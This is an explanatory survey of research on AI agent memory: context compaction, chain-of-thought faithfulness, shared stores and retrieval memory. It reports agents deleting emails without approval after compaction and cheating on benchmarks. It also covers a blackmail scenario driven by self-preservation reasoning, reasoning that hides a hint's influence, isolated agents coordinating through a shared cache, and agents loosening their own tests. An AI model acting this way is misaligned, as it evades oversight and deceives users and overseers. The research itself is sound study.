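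In preliminary tests of procedural memory, adding distracting text beyond about 500 tokens made little difference. Accuracy fell from 58.4% with about 200 tokens to 50.1% with 500, and then only to 49.5% with 2,000. But an agent's history can be hundreds of times longer than that. Earlier research found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long text, and that they do worse as the text grows, even when it contains what they need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives this decline as a reason for agents to compact their history before the window is full.

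### Rules that do not survive a summary

Compaction replaces a history H with a summary C(H). *KVMem* (2026) points out that if C discards anything, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). For example, a session in which the user approved some deletions and one in which the user forbade them could end in the same summary. The model could not then tell from the summary which session it was in.

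Prompted by a reported incident, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

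The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). These two groups may differ in other ways, since a summary that keeps the rule may be more thorough in general. The comparison of behaviour before and after compaction is also confounded, because the message telling the agent to continue came only after compaction. A better test used the same summaries and mailboxes but restated the rule in the user's next message, which cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

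That still leaves 13 sessions in which the agent broke a rule that was in its context. In the session the paper prints, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail. A restated rule then conflicts with a false account of what the user wanted.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues went on to insert 15 such rules into long conversations, tool-use logs and research sessions. On average the summaries kept 17% of them. Several things changed the odds:

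- Summaries of 10,000-token tool-use histories kept about 90% of the rules with the better compactors, and the rate fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length.
- Rules near the end of the history survived more often with most of the models that wrote summaries. The instruction to summarise comes right after the history, and the researchers think this closeness explains the effect.
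- Calling a rule important helped. With one model and prompt, retention of rules in the tool-use logs rose from 9% to 22%.
- Rules about how to carry out a task survived least often.

To see what the loss does to behaviour, they gave a model a choice between an action that obeys the rule and one that breaks it. They then computed

effective retention = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Here c_comp is the rate of obedience after the rule has gone through compaction, c_none the rate when nobody gave the rule, and c_restated the rate when the rule is restated in full after the summary. An effective retention of 0 means that the rule had no effect after compaction, and 1 means that compaction did no harm. After ordinary compaction, the model obeyed about 54% of the time. When a small model copied every rule from the user's messages into a separate list, and the harness added that list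 to the summary, obedience rose to between 93% and 96% and effective retention to between 96% and about 100%.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted the rules missing from agents' summaries over repeated compactions. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. They had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no submission that just wraps the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a rule lost from one was also missing from later ones. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

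In these runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context window, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led to the loss of the rules, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to copy out the rule against it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries kept about 81% of the users' constraints. The other study's 17% is not directly comparable, because it measured rules that researchers had planted in long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations, and it mostly covered open-weight models. In the real sessions, the largest group of constraints described what the user wanted built, and the summaries dropped only 6.2% of those. They dropped 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and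 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Both studies found that instructions about method were among the most likely to be lost.

### What is left when the history is gone

An agent can lose a third of its instructions about how to work when its context is compacted and still score well. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark, which involves replicating research papers. It scored 0.38 with the most frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less. Salle and colleagues attribute the general stability to the benchmarks, which have a fixed goal and let the agent save its work to disk and reread it.

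Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *CompAct-Bench* by replacing the history with a summary. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and stopped a successful run of each partway. One of 12 models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from that summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5. It was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more.

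The 96 programming tasks also had two conditions without any summary. In one, the agent started again from the original repository, and in the other it started from the repository as the interrupted run had left it.

| Share of the run completed before the cut | Original repository, no history | Saved repository, no history | Saved repository and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
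| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The difference between the second and third columns is the effect of the files, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of the summary. At the latest cut, the files added 56 percentage points and the summary added another 14. At the earliest cut, the summary added nothing. Each row covers only about 32 tasks, so the small differences mean little. The second column probably falls because the action budget shrinks as the cut moves later.

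The trend was the opposite in web research, where success after compaction fell from 52.9% at the earliest cut to 34.6% at the latest. An agent that has read twenty pages has usually saved nothing to disk, so its evidence exists only in the history.

Chen and colleagues compared the failed runs with the summaries the agents had read. Agents were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary had left out something critical. A summary had presented a guess as settled in 56.7% of the failures where the agent gave up or answered too early, compared with 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions. Summaries also easily lose exact numbers and exceptions to general rules, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). For example, a summary may record that a drug works against several targets but omit the doses that distinguish them.

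The material the harness discards includes the model's own reasoning. When Salle and colleagues deleted this reasoning before the summary was due, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The evidence is weak because they used three papers and two runs of each, but it suggests that a scratchpad can affect one model's performance and not another's on the same task.

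### Why a model may have to write things down

There is a theoretical reason to expect a model's written reasoning to contribute to its answers on some problems. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer can do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence, where each operation needs the result of the one before.

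Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a system can carry out without writing anything readable in between. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, they calculated that the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

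where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, because the network combines information from many tokens in pairs. In the same way, one can add eight numbers in three rounds (four pairs, then two, then one) instead of seven.

Some calculations can't be rearranged like this. Take the number 7 and apply the following rule four times: if the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add 1. The sequence is

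7 → 22 → 11 → 34 → 17

The third step must wait for the second because it depends on whether the second gave an even or an odd number. Preparing for both cases is possible, but the number of cases doubles with every step.

Suppose a very small network can do two of these steps before it has to produce a token. If it must answer at once, it has only reached 11. If it can use a scratchpad, it writes "after two steps: 11". On the next pass it reads that line, does two more steps and answers 17. The line has to include the step count because without it the network couldn't determine when to stop. If someone deletes the line between the passes, the network starts from 7 again and gets no further than 11, so for this network and this sum, the computation depends on what is written in the scratchpad.

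*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". It also proves that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer still can't solve some basic problems, such as whether one place can be reached from another by one-way roads (under standard assumptions in the theory of computation). If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

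Early experiments agree with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with intermediate steps, and 5.2% after being trained to answer without them. In another study, writing out the steps raised the success rate at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%.

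The argument has limits. A chain of more than 11,000 operations leaves room for a lot of unwritten thinking, so a large model could do the sum above in one pass and write out steps it did not need. The bound also assumes that readable tokens are the only way to pass a result back to the start of the network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the depth of unwritten computation grows with the length of the text in recurrent networks, and has no limit if the system keeps a persistent memory in a form nobody can read. For an agent with such a memory, even the full text of the scratchpad could omit most of the serial work.

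### Cutting, altering and resampling the reasoning

Whether a particular piece of reasoning mattered is therefore an empirical question, and researchers answer it by interfering with the text. Tamera Lanham and colleagues made several of these tests standard in 2023, with models that predate today's long reasoning. A changed answer is easier to interpret than an unchanged one:

| Intervention | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
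|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and demand an answer | The model still needed the missing part | The answer was settled by then, through the earlier text or without it |
| Insert an error, such as 6 × 7 = 43 | The model used the line | The model ignored the line, or noticed the error and corrected it |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | The exact wording affected the answer | The meaning was enough, or the model didn't use the text |
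| Replace one sentence with a new one drawn from the same model, and let it continue | The sentence steered what followed | The sentence didn't matter, or the model came back to the same idea later |

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared cutting with resampling. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions had 144 sentences on average. At each sentence S, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before S, writing some other sentence T in its place, and 100 times from just after S. They discarded the cases in which T meant much the same as S. The importance of S is

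D[p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A)]

where A′ is the final answer without S and A the final answer with it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, and it is zero when they are identical. Suppose the model gets the right answer 80% of the time with the sentence and 30% without it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Then D = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58.

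When Bogdan and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the sentences that did calculations appeared to matter most. When they resampled, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. The methods disagreed, for example, on a problem that asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first assumed that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which gave it 419,430 and then the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. Cutting the reasoning short there didn't show this rise, because the model had chosen the right method but hadn't yet done the calculation.

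The answer may still depend on calculations with low importance scores. Once the model has written the plan, it nearly always goes on to do the calculations, so resampling one changes little. The main analysis also covers only 20 solutions by one model, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't properly handle answers with several sufficient causes, as with the agent that had two reminders to use pnpm.

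The model may also write the deleted idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stopped reappearing, and then measured the effect. They used a scenario in which a model working with a company's email discovers an affair it can use for blackmail, and took 20 runs that led to blackmail from each of four models. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

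The experiment shows that writing down the sentence about survival had almost no effect on the plan, though someone reading the log would probably have taken it for the motive. The result doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation in the weights, which could affect the plan whether or not the model mentions it.

Macar and colleagues also found that the source of an inserted sentence matters. They added sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit. An inserted error that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore poor evidence that a model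 doesn't use its reasoning.

### Reasoning that carries an unstated hint

Written reasoning can pass on an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely, and for each they picked reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening sentences of that reasoning after the same question with the hint removed, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

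The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the reasoning was moved. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

The text therefore carried the hint's effect into a prompt that had never contained the hint, and its explanation of where the answer came from was misleading. Retained reasoning, like a retained summary, can preserve the effect of an instruction after an operator has deleted it. More generally, outputs reused as inputs can carry state between sessions assumed to be separate.

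## Experiments on retrieval stores, shared files and code repositories

Reasoning and summaries usually stay within one agent's work, but a store or repository can also pass information from one agent to another, even when nobody meant to connect them. Experiments on stores and repositories test whether an entry reaches the model, whether the agent acts on it, and whether it helps the agent.

### Two halves of one calculation

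In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents would use each other's results if they shared only a place for notes. The question arose from a July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated agents found a shared package cache and used it as a message board.

In an experiment at Tampere University in Finland, four agents each received a short arithmetic task. Two tasks were self-contained, such as finding the eighth term of a sequence. The other two were halves of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, call the result C_B, and report C_A × C_B. Another agent had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, call the result C_A, and report the same product. Neither had the other's number, so neither could calculate 39 × 34 = 1,326 alone.

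Each agent could also use a key-value store, a simple database in which every entry has a name and a value. At each step it could list the names, read an entry, write an entry or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, meant for saving intermediate work, and said nothing about other agents. All four agents were using the same store, and the entries did not show who had written them. The run went as follows:

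1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Each saved its own result. The two agents with half a calculation used the names C_A and C_B, which were in their task texts.
3. These two listed the store again and saw the name of the value they lacked.
4. Each read that value.
5. Both looked at the list once more and then submitted 1,326.

The other two agents both saved their results under "eighth_term", so the second agent's result overwrote the first's. When the first agent looked up its entry, it found 77, judged it wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. A log would record that it had read another agent's entry, but the entry did not change its answer.

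Abrahamsson built the original software, and Waseem built a second version from a written protocol without seeing the original or its results. They exchanged digital fingerprints of their files before sharing results, so that later changes could be detected. The main study departed from the planned order in some places, but the follow-up experiments that tested the cause did not.

### The shared store and one sentence in the prompt

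In those follow-ups, two GPT-6 Astra agents each held half of a calculation. Both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with one version of the software and 47 of 50 with the other. When each agent had a private store instead of a shared one, with the same commands and the same description, both got the right answer in 0 of 50 runs with each version. The agents still saved their halves in all 50 runs, but their partners could not see them.

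The original prompt also told the agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Abrahamsson and Waseem tested both kinds of store with and without this instruction. The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, in which both agents were right, first for the original software and then for the rebuilt version.

| GPT-6 Astra | Shared store | Private stores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the clause | 49 and 47 | 0 and 0 |
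| Prompt without the clause | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The interaction term for the original software is 0.98 − 0.02 − 0 + 0 = 0.96. The invented agent that typed pnpm only when it had both of its reminders showed the same pattern.

The step logs show that the clause mattered because it led agents to check the store again. Every agent with half a calculation listed the store at its first step, when the store was still empty, and its partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one listed the store again after that entry appeared. Without the clause, none did, and the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions.

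The clause also affected what the store contained. Astra agents saved a half in all 50 runs with the clause, but in only 28 and 23 runs without it. In the original software, GPT-5.4-mini saved its halves about as often either way, but the number of runs in which an agent read another agent's entry fell from 33 to 11. This model showed no such drop in the rebuilt version, but many of those runs were lost because the model often put several commands in one reply, which the software rejected.

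The shared store carried the number from one agent to the other, and a routine line in the prompt largely determined whether anyone read it. Someone who later examined only the prompts would find no mention of sharing, while the store alone would show a saved half in about 50% of the runs without that line, even though the partner almost never read it.

### Why some models never found the partner's number

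Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models and found large differences between them that did not follow the vendors' ranking of their own models. The table shows four of the nine. The first three columns of results come from the main runs with the original software. The last column comes from runs in which the researchers put both halves in the store before the agents started, which makes it an insertion test.

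| Model | Runs in which an agent saved a half | Runs with a read of another agent's entry | Both agents right | Both right with the halves already stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 48 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 50 |

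Gemini and Claude Sonnet could use a partner's number, but their agents rarely or never saved one for the partner to find. In 501 of the main runs, a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, and in 493 of those runs an agent went on to read such an entry. A model that looks self-contained in an empty store may therefore behave differently once other agents have filled it.

These results don't show that the agents meant to communicate. They saved their halves about as often in private stores as in the shared one, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that had half a calculation and had read another agent's entry, and found that only 21 referred to another worker or process.

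The task texts made the exchange easier by giving both agents the names C_A and C_B. Each run used four copies of the same model. When Waseem wrote his own prompts for the same design, both Astra agents succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs. His prompts told each agent that the other value was not given, but the software also requested less reasoning from the model, so the wording may not be the only cause of the low success rate.

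Software details could also distort the results. In that version, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost all 50 runs because it tended to write a sentence before its command, and the program accepted only the command. GPT-5-nano appeared to read other agents' entries in 17 runs, but most of those reads were accidental. Several agents had saved work under the same names, such as "calc" or "temp", so an agent looking up its own entry got whatever another agent had written over it.

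### Preferences that an agent recalls but does not act on

The Tampere agents knew which entry they needed because the task named it. Most requests don't name one. For example, a user who asks for a picnic plan probably won't tell the agent to check its notes for allergies.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested this with 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. They fed the users' chat histories to 16 systems and then ran two tests of each preference in separate sessions. The Know test asks a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test sets a task in which the preference matters but doesn't mention it, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A second model judges whether the response takes the preference into account better than a response from the same model without memory. The measure is

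utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

If an agent recalls 900 preferences and acts on 300 of them, its rate is 33%, even if it also acts on some it couldn't recall.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. GPT-4o-mini, also with the whole history, acted on 16.3%. The histories averaged about 30,000 tokens, well within GPT-4o-mini's limit of 128,000, so the model had access to the full text. Rates were lowest for preferences about health and therapy.

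Recall dropped sharply when the user had expressed the preference only in passing, for instance by asking for help with an email that happened to mention sneezing.

In systems with a retrieval store, utilisation can be low because the search misses a note or because the agent ignores a note it retrieved. A question about seasonal allergies resembles a note about pollen, but a request for a picnic plan may not, so the search may return the note for the question and miss it for the request. The agent would then pass the Know test and fail the Act test without having ignored anything, as with the note about Dana. The comparison with a memoryless response is also less informative if the model recommends antihistamines to everyone who plans a spring outing, because memory then has little room to improve the answer.

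*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checks what the search returned to separate whether the agent received a fact from whether it used it. In 55 episodes of the hardest tasks, the retrieved text contained the correct and latest value, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. Better retrieval barely changed this. In tasks that required several facts, even agents that received a clean transcript of everything ignored up to half of the facts.

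An agent may also use its memory to avoid repeating itself but fail to use it to work out what to try next. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), the identifiers an agent needs for its tools change during the test, and its record contains enough to work out the next one. Memory reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact repeated calls from 38.2 to 24.6. But when its record pointed to the correct next identifier, the model tried it within three actions only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random choice.

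Presenting the information differently can help a weak model. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, Mem0, which extracts short facts from conversations, raised GPT-4o-mini's utilisation rate to 54.6%, but they ran every retrieval system with only that model. *MemoryTax* (2026) compared Mem0 with the full text of one long conversation, using three models. Mem0 did better than the full text with GPT-4o-mini, but not with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5. Building the Mem0 store also cost more than the whole test with the full text. One conversation is little evidence, but it suggests that the gain in the preference tests may not carry over to stronger models.

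### When the facts change

An agent that follows an outdated note can do worse than it would with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with streams of 160 tasks in which the right tool for a job changed partway through, while the tasks looked the same as before. An append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, worked well until the change. In the phase when the old choices were wrong, its success rate fell to 0.210, compared with 0.309 without any memory.

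Their account of when this happens is short. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does worse than no memory when

ξη > b

If the search returns an outdated value 80% of the time and the agent follows it half of those times, the loss is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percentage points. The memory helps overall only if the gain from correct entries is larger than that loss.

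Replacing old values with new ones did not help in this experiment and also scored 0.210. That memory stored only successes, so an agent that kept choosing the old tool had no new success to replace the outdated entry. The method Zhou and colleagues propose removes an entry from searches after repeated failures but keeps it in an archive. It scored 0.950, with most errors in the first few attempts after the change.

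A deterministic program, not a language model, chose the actions in these runs, so that random variation would not obscure the effect of the memory. The figures 0.210 and 0.309 therefore apply to an agent that follows its entries by a fixed rule. They don't measure how often a language model would follow an outdated entry, which is η in the formula.

In another simulated stream, users' preferences changed. In the phase after the change, the score was 0.138 with append-only memory, compared with 0.837 without memory. Over the whole stream, the best version of the new method scored 0.910, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score without memory. The method removed the harm caused by append-only memory, but memory had little to add in this setting.

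Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had been updated. It got 58.3% right when the store kept every version active, and 89.0% with either their method or simple replacement. Replacement worked here because the new facts arrived directly in the text. The published comparison has no condition without memory, so it doesn't show whether the model did worse with outdated facts than it would have with no store.

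*When Memory Lies* (2026) compares outdated memory with no memory in agents navigating a simulated space with lethal cells. With outdated memories of the space, GPT-4o reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Removing the entries known to be outdated raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points in the harder settings. Having no memory was also competitive or safer for the Claude and Qwen models tested. Checking each entry before use made memory safer for every model.

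An agent can answer wrongly even when it has the current value. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed for 306 questions, and the model failed 36 of them. Judge models from two families both classified 16 of these failures as uses of an outdated state. Human annotators tended to classify fewer failures this way.

### What an agent loses by overwriting

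Having the model rewrite each entry when the facts change destroys the record of what was true before. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that did this scored 0.42 on questions about earlier values, while the systems that kept the old entries answered nearly all of them.

Old entries also include records of mistakes, which an agent can lose when it rewrites its memory. *AMBER* (2026) compared a web agent that only adds to its notes with MemAgent, described earlier, which rewrites its memory as it goes. One step after the environment rejected an action, MemAgent's memory contained the explanation for the rejection in every run. After two steps, it did in only 25.6% of runs, and after five, in 0.8%. After an invalid action was first rejected, MemAgent repeated it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only adds to its notes.

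An append-only memory can therefore do harm by returning outdated facts as if they were current, but it can also help by keeping a record of what failed.

### Errors that pass from one task to the next

Agents also reuse entries that were wrong from the start. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry that saves what it learns during long projects. To test whether these records affected its behaviour, the researchers replayed tasks with the memory on, with it off, and with the decisive facts pasted into the prompt.

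In a task to configure a docking program, which calculates how molecules fit together, two runs without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with memory passed all 10. The runs with the facts in the prompt passed the checks that separated the other two groups, so the agent without memory was capable of the work but didn't know the project's conventions. For example, it couldn't have worked out from chemistry which settings the team had agreed to use.

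Stored errors carried over to later tasks in the same way. Correcting the store corrected the agent's later behaviour without any change to the model or the rest of the software. This is good evidence that the store was causing those errors, although the experiment had only a few runs per task. In one of the other tasks, a run without memory worked out the required numbering convention, and the researchers treat that comparison as only suggestive.

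An attacker can steer an agent's later sessions by planting an entry in its store. *DriftGuard* addresses this threat. Harm can also build up without an attacker or any single bad entry. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which a language model repeatedly condensed an agent's text memories. The memories helped at first, but as the rewriting continued, the agent did worse than it would have without them.

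### What coding agents gain from a project's history

A coding agent starts with a large external record, the repository, even without a separate memory system. It can tell from the code which files deal with what, so a memory of past work can add less.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) built memories from the real histories of code repositories and gave them to agents working on later changes. Without memory, the agents' edits already covered 74.22% of the files the original developers changed, and only 2 of 18 combinations with memory covered more. Memory helped more with what to change inside the files. The share of target tests that went from failing to passing rose from 18.10% to between 23.15% and 28.57%, depending on the combination. The agents could apparently find the right place from the code alone, but the history contained information about how to change it that the current code did not.

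*REM* (2026) comes close to a test of an instruction file. It takes a document drawn from an earlier, related task and puts it in a file, and the prompt tells the agent to read that file first. The agent did so at the start of every run, so delivery was not in doubt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99 tasks, the results were:

| What the agent received | Tasks solved in each run of 99 | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
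|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23, 26, 25 | 452,000 | 11.9 |
| The full *REM* system | 27, 29, 26 | 374,000 | 8.8 |
| An ideal ("oracle") summary | 23 | 378,000 | 13.7 |
| A wrong summary | 23 | 431,000 | 14.4 |

The full system, which also shows the agent past edits when one of its tests fails, solved 27.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.9% without memory. By the formula given earlier, detecting a difference of this size would take about 4,200 independent runs per arm, and there were 297. Pairing the runs by task would reduce the number needed, but the gain in success is still uncertain.

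The ideal summary and the wrong one led to the same number of solved tasks, though each had only one run. A file that the agent certainly read may therefore have had little effect on whether it succeeded. The full system's savings in tokens and time are proportionally larger. An evaluation of instruction files that counted only solved tasks would miss such savings, as well as any slowdown that didn't make the agent fail.

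Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, shows how easily chance can be mistaken for a benefit. He gave a coding agent based on a small Gemma 4 model a reminder of its last finding whenever the harness had cut its history. In the first run over 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. The advantage did not persist in further runs. When Renor ran the agent without the reminder twice under identical conditions, the outcomes differed on 19% of the tasks.

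His combined results rule out gains of more than about 6 percentage points and harms of more than about 8. A better reminder might still work. The harness had something to insert at only 47% to 65% of the points where it cut the history, so the two arms did not differ at the rest. The software also produced the reminders, and notes that the agent writes for itself might have a different effect.

### Thirty agents and one issue tracker

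A repository can also hold the shared memory of a group of agents. In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) describe a system at their company, Socket, in which about 30 coding agents work on one product. A timer starts each agent, which reads the project's GitHub page, does one limited piece of work and stops. The agents send each other no messages and retain nothing between runs except what is on GitHub: reports of problems (issues), proposed changes (pull requests), test results and reviews. The system is a working example of stigmergy, the termites' method described earlier.

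The number of accepted changes rose from 2.2 a day to about 35 as the company introduced the agents. But the agents also created most of their own work, filing 95% of the 704 new issues. Accepted changes closed 450 of these issues as fixed. At least 25 of the fixes were wrong or incomplete, and 7 of those reached users uncorrected. An agent that later reads "fixed" on an issue with a bad fix gets false information from the record that all the agents rely on. The same record also helped to correct the bad fixes, because bug-hunting agents reported most of them within a day.

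The agents could also alter the checks on their own work. They wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automated testing procedures, including some that loosened the checks, and people reviewed these changes. The maintainer made all 16 changes to the agents' instructions.

These observations come from one company over about two weeks. They show that agents can keep a project going with a shared record as their only lasting memory. The rise in accepted changes can't be credited to that record, because the number of agents, their instructions and the tests were all changing during that time. Jiang and Lysenko plan a removal test that would give better evidence of the record's effect. They will hide either all the notes in the issue threads or only those more than a week old from randomly chosen runs, and compare the results.

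### How crowded an environment has to be

Traces in a shared environment are useful only if agents find them while they are still valid, which should happen more often when there are more agents. Khushiyant (2025), in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied this in a simulation where simple rule-based agents, without language models, search a grid for food. The agents can remember what they have found and leave marks that fade with time. Khushiyant's theory predicts that marks become the better basis for coordination above a critical density of 0.23 agents per cell.

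Seven agents on a small grid of 225 cells had a performance score of 927 with neither private memory nor marks, 1,564 with private memory alone and 910 with marks alone. Agents that moved at random scored 1,117. Khushiyant argues that marks alone did not help because agents without memory misread them, for example by following an old food signal to a place where the food had run out.

On grids of 900 and 2,500 cells, with 180 to 625 agents, the groups that relied on marks had the higher overall score at every density tested. Khushiyant concludes that these groups begin to score higher at about 0.20 agents per cell, close to the predicted value. But 0.20 was the lowest density in this part of the experiment, and they were already well ahead there. The published runs on large grids at much lower densities compare only the amount of food, so the overall scores could cross at any density below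 0.20.

The result also depends on the measure. The overall score combines exploration, food and coordination, with weights that Khushiyant set by hand. But the agents with memory collected more food at every density, even the highest. With 625 agents on the largest grid, they collected 22.6 units each, while those that relied on marks collected 19.7.

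## Evidence that people's expectations act as memory

An operator may expect an agent to be careful after watching it work for months, after reading an advertisement, or out of a general belief about computers. Only the first of these expectations holds information about the agent's own past. An expectation works as memory when it meets two conditions:

1. The agent's past behaviour formed it.
2. It later changes what the agent reads or how people train it.

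An operator might write "ask before restarting the server" in the instruction file on the agent's first day, perhaps because of a prior belief about agents in general. If the operator instead adds the line because the agent has twice restarted the server without asking, it contains information about those two events. The file looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing why the operator wrote the line. The second condition fails if the operator notices the restarts but never writes, corrects or withholds anything because of them, since the operator's knowledge then has no effect on what the agent does.

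### Rebuilding a familiar persona

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with little warning. Some users had come to regard the assistant as a friend or partner, and they tried to get the old personality back. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied how people create, maintain and recover such companions, using 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews.

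Several participants gave ChatGPT custom instructions (text that applies to every conversation) only after a personality had emerged in their chats. They also kept "memory documents" in programs such as Google Docs, with milestones and descriptions of the companion. One participant, who had saved a statement in which the companion called itself "wire-borne", explained, "I keep that document in case I need to remind him". This meets both conditions, since the companion's earlier replies shaped the user's idea of it and the user then fed that idea back as text. Another participant's relationship began as role-play of a television character, so instructions that restore that persona mostly restore what the user already had in mind.

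The documents hold only part of the memory. Someone also has to choose what goes into them, remove what is out of date and notice when the companion needs reminding. Some participants left much of this to the companion and so held less of the memory themselves.

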